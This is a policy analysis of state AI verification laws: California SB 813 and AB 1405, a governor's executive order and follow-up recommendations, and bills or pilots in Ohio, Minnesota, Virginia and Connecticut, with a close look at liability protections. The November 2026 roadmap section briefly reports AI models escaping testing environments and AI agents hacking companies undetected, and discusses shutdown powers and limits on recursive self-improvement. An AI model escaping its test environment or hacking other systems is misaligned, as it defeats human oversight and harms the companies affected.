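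The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what legislation will cost the state. The action history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026) shows that on May 12 the committee placed the bill on the suspense file, where expensive bills wait for a decision. On May 23 the committee held the bill there. It could return in 2026 because California's legislative sessions last two years.

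McNerney brought SB 813 back on January 5, 2026 with a different design. A new California AI Standards and Safety Commission would take over from the Attorney General. It would designate the private bodies, which the bill now called IVOs, and advise state agencies that used or bought AI. It could also write regulations and charge fees. Each IVO would carry out the plan for reducing AI risks that it had submitted with its application. The new design partly addressed the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about technical expertise.

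The revised digest, which CalMatters prints with the changes from earlier versions, no longer mentioned certification or the presumption that protected developers. The Appropriations Committee approved the new version 5–2 on January 22, and the full Senate passed it 31–7 on January 27.

Neither house ever held a floor vote on a version of SB 813 with a safe harbor. The March and May 2025 versions got no further than Senate committees, and McNerney removed the safe harbor before the Senate's first floor vote. The bill's passage is therefore evidence that the legislature supported private AI verification, but it is little evidence of whether legislators would have granted legal protection in exchange.

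### Two levels of safety standards

By June 2026, McNerney was working with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee and had her own bill on AI auditors, Assembly Bill 1405. They announced that AB 1405 would create a registry of auditors and SB 813 would supply standards for those auditors to use. The June 16 version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

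This version moved the commission to the new Business and Consumer Services Agency and gave it seven members. The governor would appoint five: an academic who studied AI safety and one representative each from a larger AI business, a smaller AI business, civil society and workers. The Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board, or people they chose, would fill the other two seats.

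The commission would write two levels of standards for the AI systems and uses it covered. Auditors would use the minimum compliance standard to help decide whether a system met the safety and security requirements of state law, and IVOs would use the advanced safety standard to help decide whether it went substantially beyond them. Outside experts could propose advanced standards to the commission. In its July 1 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called IVOs "super-auditors." For the driving application, an ordinary auditor might check that the developer met the legal requirements for driverless vehicles, and an IVO might then check whether its testing matched the best in the industry.

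This was closer to the theory of regulatory markets than the 2025 versions, since a public body would have defined what counted as safe enough. The commission would also have had to consider whether an applicant could verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk, given the system's purpose and foreseeable misuse. But a developer would have gained little from passing the advanced tier beyond a better reputation. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, thought that was worth having because developers who exceeded the minimum could credibly show it.

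The list of supporters had grown since 2025 and now included Children Now, Oakland Privacy, the Omidyar Network and the Little Hoover Commission, a state body that reviews government operations. None of the consumer groups that had opposed the bill in 2025 was on the July list of opponents or among the supporters, so removing the legal protection may have ended their opposition without gaining their support.

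The trade groups still objected. The Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it, said seven people could not know enough to oversee standards for health care, finance, transportation and everything else that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the usual procedures for state regulations, such as public comment and court review. TechNet warned that a California definition of going "substantially" beyond the law would add to a patchwork of state rules. It also pointed to two companion chatbot bills, then before the legislature, that had their own auditing requirements.

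Encode, an AI policy group, wanted the legislature to share the power to appoint the commission's members. In July, McNerney agreed to amendments that let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee each appoint one member. The commission seat meant for the president of the accountancy board would go instead to an accountant with AI experience. The commission would have to align its work with existing auditing standards where practicable, and would review its own standards "regularly" instead of every year. The amendments also introduced the clause that makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

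### What disappeared before the final vote

Later amendments removed the commission, both levels of standards, the optional pilot programs and the condition that AB 1405 also become law. The Government Operations Agency took over what remained. Supporters had praised several of the dropped features in July. The Alliance for Secure AI had liked having a standing body that could keep standards up to date, and the Omidyar Network had described the two levels as central to the plan.

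CalMatters' marked-up versions show that the definition of a "covered AI audit" also changed. In the first draft without a commission, the audit would assess whether an AI system or model met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements of state law. In the signed text, it assesses the company's internal controls. An auditor could therefore confirm that the developer of the driving application had a sound procedure for testing its software without deciding whether the software was safe.

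The requirements for IVOs changed similarly. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods, but it no longer has to consider whether the applicant can verify that the risk level is appropriate. An IVO can still tell a developer that its system is too dangerous, but the law doesn't require it to pass or fail the system.

The Assembly passed the final version 53–4, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 37–0 on August 30, according to the official actions on GovBuddy. The Senate's 31–7 vote in January was on a different text. The final bill created no commission and no California safety standard, which probably made it easier to support.

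Accounts of the law also mix up the bill's versions. GovBuddy's page opens with a summary, marked as verified in September 2026, that describes the commission from the January version. The enacted text lower on the same page has no commission.

### What the signed law requires

SB 813 became Chapter 179 of California's 2026 statutes. It assigns most of its duties to the Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must develop and publish requirements for applying to become an IVO, criteria for choosing among applicants, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

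An applicant must show that it is qualified, describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it plans to use, and supply any documents the agency needs to check the application. The 2025 versions required a similar plan, but it had to cover much more, including whistleblower protection, incident reports and what would happen when a certified developer stopped complying. At a minimum, the agency must consider an applicant's ability to assess AI risks, its technical staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and its independence from the companies it assesses.

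The law has no fixed term for a designation. In its procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, the agency has to take account of these problems:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- false statements of importance in an application, report or disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- poor documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
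- lapses in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity belongs on the list because an IVO may hold a developer's most sensitive information. Harm from a system that the IVO had assessed was a ground for revocation in March 2025 but is no longer on the list. This change fits a law under which IVOs no longer certify safety, though the agency could probably still treat a serious accident as a reason to question an IVO's competence.

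The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Industry had complained in 2025 that the bill excluded it. Under the signed law, company engineers will help identify standards and shape the criteria for IVOs. The agency must consult other groups "as appropriate," including consumer, labor and civil society organizations.

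Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than twelve months after its designation. The report must summarize its standards and methods and disclose changes to its application and to any funding or governance policies that affect its independence. An IVO can redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must explain the redactions where it safely can and keep the original for five years.

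The legislature will learn from these reports how IVOs work, but not much about what they find. Under the March 2025 text, an MRO would have had to report the combined results of its assessments, any fixes it had ordered, and whether developers had made them. That information could have helped the state assess whether private verification was reducing risk. The agency might be able to ask for this information when it writes its requirements, but the law doesn't oblige it to.

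The law is also vague about standards. The agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it develops its criteria for IVOs, and the working groups will help to identify them, but the law doesn't require anyone to choose a standard that an AI system should meet. The clause on evidence covers only audits that follow a standard "identified under this chapter," so if the agency doesn't publish a clear list, the two sides in a lawsuit may have to argue about which standards count.

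The definitions also seem to conflict with a later clause. They classify an IVO as a kind of AI auditor and say that AI auditors conduct compliance audits, but the later clause lets IVOs register without conducting them. The legislature probably wanted to admit organizations that specialize in testing for dangerous capabilities and have no interest in compliance work. The agency will have to reconcile the two provisions.

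SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading, at least about this law. McNerney also overstated the law's effect when he said after the final vote that it would "ensure the creation of independent, third-party assessments." The state will approve organizations that can carry out assessments, but developers might not request any. The law also sets no deadline for the agency to designate the first IVO.

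### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813. AB 1405 sets up the registry and holds auditors to standards of independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Because both bills became law, SB 813 could have taken effect even if the condition linking them had remained.

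AB 1405 also changed on its way through the legislature. Under the 2025 version, auditors would have to enroll with the Government Operations Agency before carrying out audits required by other state laws or regulations, and companies could search for an auditor in a central database. Enrolled auditors could not prevent employees from reporting violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. Enrollment money would go into a special fund to pay for the program, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version. Bauer-Kahan planned further amendments in 2026 to create the registry, so these details may differ from the law that Newsom signed.

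The registry is meant to address the lack of an established AI auditing profession, which had repeatedly blocked stricter requirements. Earlier versions of SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, and SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, would have required independent audits, but legislators removed those requirements before the bills became law. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent." They said it lacked common procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits.

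The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this as an argument for creating a framework. It reasoned that if the main obstacle to mandatory audits was that nobody knew who was qualified to do them, the state should first decide who was. The committee had a point, but a registry can't create a profession by itself. Lawmakers hesitate to require audits when there are no qualified auditors, and few companies may pay for audits that aren't required. SB 813 and AB 1405 address the supply of auditors and leave demand mostly to the companies.

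The two laws also divide the work less clearly than the June and July drafts did. In those drafts, every auditor would register, and the best would become IVOs and apply higher standards. IVOs still have a special designation, but they no longer have a higher standard to apply.

### The November 2026 roadmap

Newsom moved to speed up both laws nine days after signing them. He cited reports that people had tried to use AI to create biological weapons and that AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases without anyone noticing for months. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to finish and publish its requirements for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. The order also sets a December 1, 2027 deadline for work under another section of the Government Code. It doesn't name the bill that section comes from, but the bill must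 be AB 1405, because the governor's office says the order accelerated both laws.

Newsom's executive order could speed up the agency's work but could not amend SB 813 to require developers to hire IVOs, so he told the agency to recommend changes to the law by November 16. The agency was to consider whether large frontier developers should have IVOs working inside their laboratories, and whether IVOs should verify the safety reports these companies must already file. It was also to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models and a broader definition of the incidents that companies must report.

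The state released the recommendations on November 18. The agency had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who developed the theory of regulatory markets. The recommended system, as summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), is much more demanding than SB 813's. The state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies. Independent bodies would test the companies' systems and verify compliance throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

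SB 813 addresses whether IVOs can assess a system "in operation," but several of the incidents that alarmed Newsom involved models that escaped from testing environments. Checks that began only after release would have come too late. The state also wants the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. It could not police this without some access to what companies do before release.

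AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed the combination of government standards and independent verification, and agreed with the recommendation that IVOs make monitoring progress toward recursive self-improvement their first priority. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI praised the section on IVOs but pointed out that it left the legislature to decide who would choose and pay the IVOs. Both comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions and therefore not a good source for industry's objections.

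Most of these recommendations need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, called the report "a starting point" and said he would work with the legislature to put standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers into law. Becerra could also change the deadlines in Newsom's order, but the January 2028 deadline in SB 813 would remain unless the legislature amended it.

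Fathom (2026) announced that the report reflected its own recommendations and described it as a roadmap for implementing the new laws. By the state's account, the report goes further, because it includes the baseline standards and mandatory verification, neither of which is part of SB 813. None of the main recommendations the state lists offers companies protection from lawsuits in return. In October 2025 Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, had presented legal protection as companies' reward for volunteering for verification, but he now urged the states and the federal government to make verification mandatory.

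## Verification schemes in other states

Outside California, bills in Ohio and Minnesota keep the original trade of legal protection for private verification. Virginia reduced its licensing plan to a study. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program that starts in October 2027. Illinois instead requires the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits every year.

### Licenses in Ohio and Minnesota

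Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced in the 2025–2026 session, the Attorney General would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI models and applications. Verification would be voluntary for developers. An applicant for a license would name the risks its verification would cover and, for each one, propose an acceptable level, a way to measure it, and targets for the products it assessed. Its plan would also have to cover monitoring after release, the incidents that developers must report, and what happens to developers that fall short.

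The bill avoids several problems that critics found in California's March 2025 version. The Attorney General could license an IVO for only some of the risks the IVO proposed to cover, and the license would list those risks and any limits on which part of the market it applied to. An IVO licensed only for chatbots couldn't validly verify the driving application in the California committee's example. The Attorney General would also not be required to license anyone.

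Hadfield and Clark want the government to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Ohio's bill would instead let each IVO propose its own level, and the Attorney General would judge whether the plan was adequate. If one IVO accepted driving applications that crash as often as the average human driver and another required half as many crashes, the Attorney General could license both, and developers could choose the more lenient one. The Attorney General could perhaps prevent this by writing rules about what every plan must contain, but the bill doesn't require a common minimum.

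The Attorney General must revoke an IVO's license if a product it verified causes a material harm of the type the IVO was meant to prevent. One fatal crash could be enough, even if the IVO had done its job well and the application crashed less often than its target allowed. This is hard to reconcile with an acceptable level of risk, since any level above zero means that some accidents will happen. The bill lets the Attorney General give the IVO a chance to fix the problem first if the public interest requires it. I expect most Attorneys General would use that exception often, which would make the rule much less strict in practice.

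An Attorney General would have more information about IVOs than California's agency is sure to get. Each IVO would report annually to the legislature, the Attorney General and the state auditor. The report would give the combined results of its assessments, the fixes it had ordered, whether companies had made them, and a list of every product it had verified. The state could also spend license fees on auditing IVOs, but the bill sets no schedule for audits and doesn't clearly require any.

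IVOs could change their tests and requirements as soon as they notified the Attorney General, who would then have six months to reject the changes. After a rejection, the IVO would have 30 days to revise its plan and decide whether it needed to reassess any products. Making changes immediately would help IVOs keep their tests current, but an IVO could also weaken a test, describe the change as an improvement, and use the weaker version for about seven months.

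Another Ohio clause requires an IVO to revoke a product's verification if the developer or a "deployer," a company that puts the product into use, fails to meet the IVO's requirements or cooperate with its monitoring. In the California example, the fleet company ignored safety problems it had noticed. If Ohio's clause is read literally, the developer could lose its verification for every customer because of one such company. An IVO might avoid this by verifying the application separately for each fleet.

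The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (introduced text dated March 24, 2026) is very similar to Ohio's bill, but the commissioner of commerce would issue the licenses. It defines "security vendor," a term for outside testing companies, but never uses it again, whereas Ohio's bill uses the term in its licensing requirements. The two bills probably share a source, perhaps the model legislation that Fathom developed from Dean Ball's plan.

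Neither bill forbids unlicensed organizations from testing AI systems, but only verification by a licensed IVO would give a developer a presumption against liability in a lawsuit over an injury.

### Who would supervise the IVOs

The Ohio and Minnesota bills would each create an advisory council. Ohio's Attorney General could hand licensing to the council, while Minnesota's commissioner would have to hand over both licensing and auditing. Each official would choose the council's size and all its members, including at least one from civil society.

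Conflict-of-interest rules would bar members from working for an AI developer or deployer, or owning shares in companies whose business consists largely of AI. For a year after leaving, members could not take a job with an AI company or an IVO.

These rules may exclude too many people. Both bills define a deployer as anyone who puts an AI system into operation in the state, which would include a university that runs a chatbot for its students. Read literally, the ban on working for a deployer could exclude many of the academics best able to judge an IVO's plan, even though both bills list educational institutions among the places a civil society member could come from. Ohio's bill would let members hold AI shares through mutual funds, but Minnesota's has no such exception, so an ordinary retirement fund might disqualify someone.

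Minnesota's bill also requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI "community," while Ohio's bill uses the word "industry." Most people who know how to test AI systems belong to the AI community in some sense. A committee could easily correct the wording, but Minnesota would still have to find supervisors who understand advanced AI and have no ties to the companies that build it.

The bills differ on IVOs' conflicts of interest. Ohio's Attorney General would have to write rules on them, including rules on disclosing funding sources. Minnesota's commissioner could write rules but wouldn't have to, and the bill otherwise relies on the policies each IVO proposes in its application.

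### Virginia's study

Virginia's legislators also began by proposing a verification scheme. Virginia's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have created a framework for IVOs under the Virginia Information Technologies Agency. A House committee's February 2 substitute for the companion bill, *House Bill No. 797* (2026), would have required IVOs to get a license from that agency. Legislators then replaced both plans with an instruction to study the idea.

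Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the bills, which order a study, in April. Fathom (2026) announced that Virginia had become the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation. This is accurate only if ordering a study counts as advancing the framework. Virginia has not created a license, approved any IVOs or given developers any legal protection.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, the enacted form of SB 384, requires the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what effects it would have. The commission must consider the size of the risks from AI, whether measurable indicators of those risks exist, and what standards already apply to companies. It must also consider how people judge whether those standards work, what other states do, and what a framework would cost. If the commission recommends a framework,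 it must then consider whether the state could license IVOs and which agency could run the program.

The question about measurable indicators is good because a regulatory market can't work well without them. But legal protection isn't on the list, so the commission could recommend a framework without deciding what developers should get for taking part or what injured people might lose.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, provides $25,000 for the evaluation. That might pay for a review of existing research but not for much testing of AI systems.

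The report was due on November 1, 2026, but the commission (JCOTS) had scheduled its last meeting of the year for November 4. The commission doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. Legislators could take up any recommendations in Virginia's next regular session, which begins in January 2027.

### Which Connecticut law contains the pilot

Connecticut enacted its pilot program twice in one week, so conflicting accounts of it may each describe a real law. The first version was section 33 of Senate Bill 5, which became Public Act 26-15. The bill history for the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) shows that Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill on May 27, 2026. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) announced the signing on June 2, which probably explains why some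 accounts give that date.

Lamont also signed House Bill 5222 on June 2, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The bill became the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). Section 67 immediately repealed the pilot in Public Act 26-15, and section 47 replaced it with a similar one, which is the current program. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) confirms that the second pilot replaces the first.

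The first version would have run from July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2030. The current one runs six months longer, from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. The first version also required the state to sign a memorandum of understanding with each IVO, setting out which harms its program would address. The current law drops the memorandum and requires applicants to describe those harms in their applications.

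House Bill 5222 passed 145–5 in the House and 35–1 in the Senate. Those votes are weak evidence of support for IVOs because the act is 153 pages long and also covers cannabis, facial recognition, fire inspections and juice bars.

### How the pilot will work

The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to assess whether AI models follow best practices for preventing personal injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms. As in Ohio and Minnesota, each applicant proposes its own acceptable levels of risk, measurements and targets. Applicants must also explain, where appropriate, how their methods fit with guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

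The pilot covers "artificial intelligence models," which section 47 doesn't define, while the Ohio and Minnesota bills cover models and applications. Under the pilot, an IVO could probably assess the model inside a driving application, but whether it could verify the whole product is less clear. Many dangerous faults could lie outside the model, such as in how the application passes the model's decisions to the brakes.

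An IVO must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting in which people use it. The act also requires IVOs to share data with the department and report to it every year, though the Office of Legislative Research's analysis names the attorney general as the recipient of the reports. Developers that take part must do so in a way that is "transparent to the public," but the act doesn't specify what they must publish.

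The department has more discretion over failing IVOs than officials in Ohio or Minnesota would, because it may suspend or revoke an approval but never has to. Harm from a verified model is a ground for doing so only if it reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods, standards or processes. This makes more sense than Ohio's rule because it distinguishes harm that reflects poor verification from harm that occurs despite sound verification. But it also requires the department to investigate why the harm occurred, and the legislature told it to run the pilot "within available appropriations," with no dedicated funding.

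Developers have a weak legal incentive to volunteer. The legislature's original statement of purpose for Senate Bill 5 included applications for "safe harbor programs," but the enacted pilot only lets a developer offer its verification as evidence in some private lawsuits.

### What the university can learn from the pilot

The department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, in consultation with the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy. The institute will develop the criteria and send a report to the legislature by January 31, 2029. It may consider whether the program reached its targets for reducing harm, how many companies took part, how good the standards were, and how the program affected innovation. The department must also review other states' laws and recommend legislation for Connecticut and other states to recognize each other's IVOs where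 useful.

The legislature delayed the start of the pilot by three months without moving these deadlines, so the evaluation can cover at most fifteen months instead of eighteen. The department will spend some of that time choosing IVOs, which must then find developers and assess their models.

Suppose, generously, that IVOs verified ten models on the first day, and that without verification each would cause a serious accident once every five years. The ten models would then cause an average of 2.5 accidents over fifteen months, or 1.25 if verification prevented half of them. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The developers that volunteer may also be more careful than the rest, which would make verification look more effective than it was.

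The evaluation could still show whether anyone wants to take part, what verification costs, and whether the IVOs find faults that developers then fix. No state has these results yet. The pilot will continue for more than two years after the institute's report, but the act doesn't require a second evaluation at the end.

Public Act 26-15 still creates a separate working group to evaluate state laws establishing IVOs, among many other subjects. The Connecticut General Assembly reserved at least six of the group's voting seats for people from companies or trade associations that develop or use AI, or from related industries.

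### Licensing, requiring and rewarding audits

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year. Developers can't opt out of an audit they think isn't worth the cost, which the schemes in Ohio, Minnesota and Connecticut would allow.

A law for large frontier developers covers far fewer companies than can join those schemes. Connecticut's whistleblower rules use the same term for a company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under a similar definition, the developer of the driving application would be exempt unless it also trained a very large model.

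A state can license auditors, require audits or reward audits, and it can do any of these without the others. Licensing determines whose audits the state recognizes, but only a requirement or a reward gives developers a reason to hire an auditor. Ohio and Minnesota would combine licensing with a reward, while Illinois requires audits.

Another part of Public Act 26-15 rewards employers for testing without requiring them to use a state-approved tester. A court hearing certain job discrimination claims about automated hiring tools may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, including its quality and how recent it was.

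The table compares the measures on IVOs in Ohio, Minnesota, Virginia and Connecticut.

| Measure | Who approves verifiers | Is checking voluntary? | What verifiers check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 | Attorney General, who may delegate to a council | Yes | Models and applications, for risks of injury and property damage | Introduced in the 2025–2026 session |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Commissioner of commerce, who must delegate to a council | Yes | Models and applications, for risks of injury and property damage | Introduced in 2026 |
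| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | No one | No checking scheme | Nothing | Study enacted, with a report due November 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100, section 47 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Yes | Models, for risks of injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms | Enacted, running from October 2027 to March 2031 |

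## What legal protection a verified developer would get

A short clause in each bill determines how verification affects a case in court. The table lists the rules from strongest to weakest and shows how each would apply to the pedestrian case, in which a fleet company noticed serious problems with a certified driving application and used it anyway.

| Rule | Developer | Fleet company | Would a jury hear the case? |
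|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025: affirmative defense | Wins unless its misconduct was intentional | Same protection | Almost never |
| Ohio HB 628: presumption against liability | Wins unless the family proves one of six kinds of misconduct | Same protection, but may lose it for recklessness | Only with strong evidence of misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025: presumption of reasonable care | Has a presumption that contrary evidence can overcome | No protection | Yes, if the family has evidence of carelessness or a defect |
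| Connecticut pilot, first version: admissible evidence | Can show the jury its verification | Little help, given what it knew | As under ordinary law |
| SB 813 as signed: relevant evidence | Can point to an audit | Little help, given what it knew | As under ordinary law |

### A certificate as a complete defense

The March 26, 2025 version of SB 813 made a certificate "an affirmative defense to liability" for personal injury or property damage. An affirmative defense, if the defendant proves it, defeats a claim even when the plaintiff has proved everything else. The pedestrian's family could have proved that the developer skipped a basic test that would have revealed the fault, and still lost. To prove its defense, the developer would have needed only a certificate that was valid on the day of the crash. A judge could then have ended the case before trial.

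The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee called "an extremely high bar." The exception would not have covered the fleet company, which was careless and perhaps reckless but didn't mean to kill anyone. The committee read the defense as protecting anyone who used a certified system, including deployers and end users. The defense would also have blocked claims over a certified chatbot that encouraged suicide, even though SB 243, then a pending bill on companion chatbots, gave families a specific right to sue.

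Under the bill, a developer's protection would have depended only on whether its certificate was in force at the time of the injury. The consumer and child advocates who opposed the bill gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. They wrote that the drone's developer would have kept its protection even if the Attorney General had already taken steps against the private body that certified the drone, and even if that body had begun to withdraw the certificate. Under the same rule, a careful developer would have lost its defense if its certificate had expired the day before the injury.

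The family's best argument might have been that the certificate didn't cover the software in the vehicle. Large updates would have required a new certificate, so a developer that had changed its application since certification might have faced a dispute over whether the defense applied.

### Ohio's presumption against liability

Ohio's HB 628, introduced on December 11, 2025, would create a "rebuttable presumption against liability." This sounds much milder than an affirmative defense, but the bill restricts what evidence can rebut it. Under the Ohio General Assembly's text, the plaintiff must show that the defendant did at least one of these things:

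- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- obtained verification through material misrepresentations or omissions
- failed to keep to what it had told the IVO
- failed to meet a condition of the verification
- failed to disclose new risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards, or other information the IVO required
- failed to make a correction that the IVO had ordered

The plaintiff must also show that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning one connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The plaintiff must prove both points by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than the usual "more likely true than not." If jurors thought it 60 percent likely that the developer hid a braking fault from its IVO, that would meet the usual standard but not this one.

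Ordinary negligence isn't on the list. If the developer tested its application carelessly but was honest with the IVO and did everything it asked, the family would lose. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), the official summary for Ohio's legislators, repeats the list without mentioning this omission. A special list with a higher standard of proof would be pointless if ordinary evidence of carelessness could also rebut the presumption. The family's lawyer could still argue that the list isn't exhaustive, because the bill says that a plaintiff "may" rebut the presumption in these ways.

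The presumption is "against liability" in general, so it would apply to claims that the application was defective as well as to negligence claims. In practice, it is closer to immunity with exceptions than to a presumption that the developer was careful. Minnesota's bill would also create a presumption against liability.

Ohio's rule is still narrower than California's first one. The injury must arise from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify for that product. If the IVO checked the driving application only for protection against hackers, the developer would get no presumption when the vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian. If the IVO's license covered only one part of the market, the application would also have to belong to that part.

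The fleet company could also claim the presumption, but its position would be weak because sending out vehicles it knew had serious safety problems looks reckless. The family could probably get its claim against the company to a jury. The developer would be safer because the exceptions concern what "the defendant" did, so the fleet company's recklessness wouldn't remove the developer's presumption. To reach a jury against the developer, the family would need strong evidence that the developer itself behaved recklessly or failed to meet its obligations to the IVO. Most of that evidence would be in the developer's and the IVO's files.

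The requirement of proximate cause could protect even a developer that lied to its IVO. Verification is voluntary in Ohio's bill, so the developer could argue that the vehicle would have been on the street even without verification, and that the lie didn't cause the death. A court might reply that it is enough that the hidden fault caused the death. The legislature could settle this by canceling the presumption for any developer that obtained its verification dishonestly.

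### The presumption of reasonable care

The May 1, 2025 version of SB 813 also had a rebuttable presumption, but a much weaker one. If a certified system injured someone, the court would presume that "the developer exercised reasonable care." The plaintiff could overcome this by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption," according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The presumption protected only developers, so the fleet company would have faced an ordinary negligence claim.

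California's Evidence Code has two kinds of rebuttable presumption. Section 604 covers presumptions that affect the burden of producing evidence. The law presumes, for example, that a correctly addressed and properly mailed letter arrived. If the addressee testifies that it never came, the presumption disappears and the jury decides whom to believe. Section 606 covers presumptions that affect the burden of proof, which are harder to overcome because the other side must persuade the jury that the presumed fact is false.

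The May 2025 wording is closer to section 604, since a plaintiff had only to introduce contrary evidence. The match isn't exact, because section 604 requires evidence that could support a contrary finding, while the bill required evidence that the court "finds" contrary. A strict judge might have taken that as permission to weigh the evidence before the jury saw it. Section 606 could arguably apply instead, because it covers presumptions that serve a wider public policy, such as encouraging certification. But the bill stated how a plaintiff could overcome the presumption, and a court would probably have followed that specific instruction.

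The choice between the two sections would have made little difference to most negligence claims, because neither presumption would have required much more of the plaintiff than the law already does. The pedestrian's family already has to produce evidence that the developer was careless, or the judge will dismiss the claim before it reaches a jury. The same evidence would have overcome a section 604 presumption. Section 606 would have required the family to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which a negligence plaintiff already has to prove by the same standard.

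The presumption could have helped developers in two situations. First, a California defendant that wants to end a case before trial usually has to begin by producing evidence that the plaintiff can't prove some part of the claim. A certificate might have met that requirement at little expense, leaving the plaintiff to respond with evidence, perhaps from an expensive expert. Second, when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness, a court may presume negligence under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur and require the defendant to answer. The certificate would have created an opposing presumption, and the bill didn't specify which should prevail.

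The presumption did not affect strict products liability claims, where care is no defense. If the driving application counts as a product, a court could have accepted that the developer was careful and still required it to justify its design. If it isn't a product, the family is left with a negligence claim, where the presumption applied but was easy to overcome.

The Senate Appropriations Committee thought that the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they would otherwise have dropped, which is odd because the presumption favored defendants. Its warning that court proceedings would become more complex was more plausible, since lawyers would have had new questions to argue about, even though the answers would rarely have decided the case. The committee put the staff costs of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500.

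Ohio's bill and the May 2025 version of California's SB 813 both offer certified developers a "rebuttable presumption," but Ohio's would protect them far more. Evidence of ordinary carelessness would overcome California's presumption but not Ohio's.

### When California dropped the presumption

The digest on BillSponsor shows that the presumption was gone from the bill by January 5, 2026, and the Senate floor analysis of January 23 confirms this. IVOs would still have certified AI models and applications, but the analysis describes no effect on lawsuits. TechNet's complaint in the analysis that the bill "lacks clear incentives" is consistent with the loss of protection in court.

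The cost estimate in the same analysis could easily mislead someone who read only that part. It repeats the Appropriations Committee's estimate from May 2025 and still refers to a rebuttable presumption and to the Attorney General's staff designating private bodies, though a new commission had taken over that job.

According to the Assembly privacy committee's summary, the June 16, 2026 version also had no rule favoring verified developers. It provided only that the bill would not create liability "solely" because someone failed to follow one of the commission's standards. From January until the July amendments, the bill offered developers no special treatment in court for passing an IVO's checks.

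### Connecticut's two kinds of protection

The first version of Connecticut's pilot, which Public Act 26-100 has since replaced, made evidence of verification "admissible solely in a civil action brought by a private party" over personal injury or property damage. The suit also had to concern a risk within the verification's approved scope.

Under the first version's wording, the pedestrian's family would have had to prove the same things as in any other case, but the developer could have shown the jury its verification. That would have helped the developer somewhat, because a certificate is a statement made outside court, and the rule against hearsay can keep such statements from a jury. A statute that declares the certificate admissible helps the developer overcome that objection, but jurors remain free to ignore the certificate.

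The pilot also covers privacy violations, but the first version didn't let a developer use its verification in a private suit over privacy alone. In that version, the Connecticut General Assembly also specified that verification would create no "presumption, inference or defense" in enforcement cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency.

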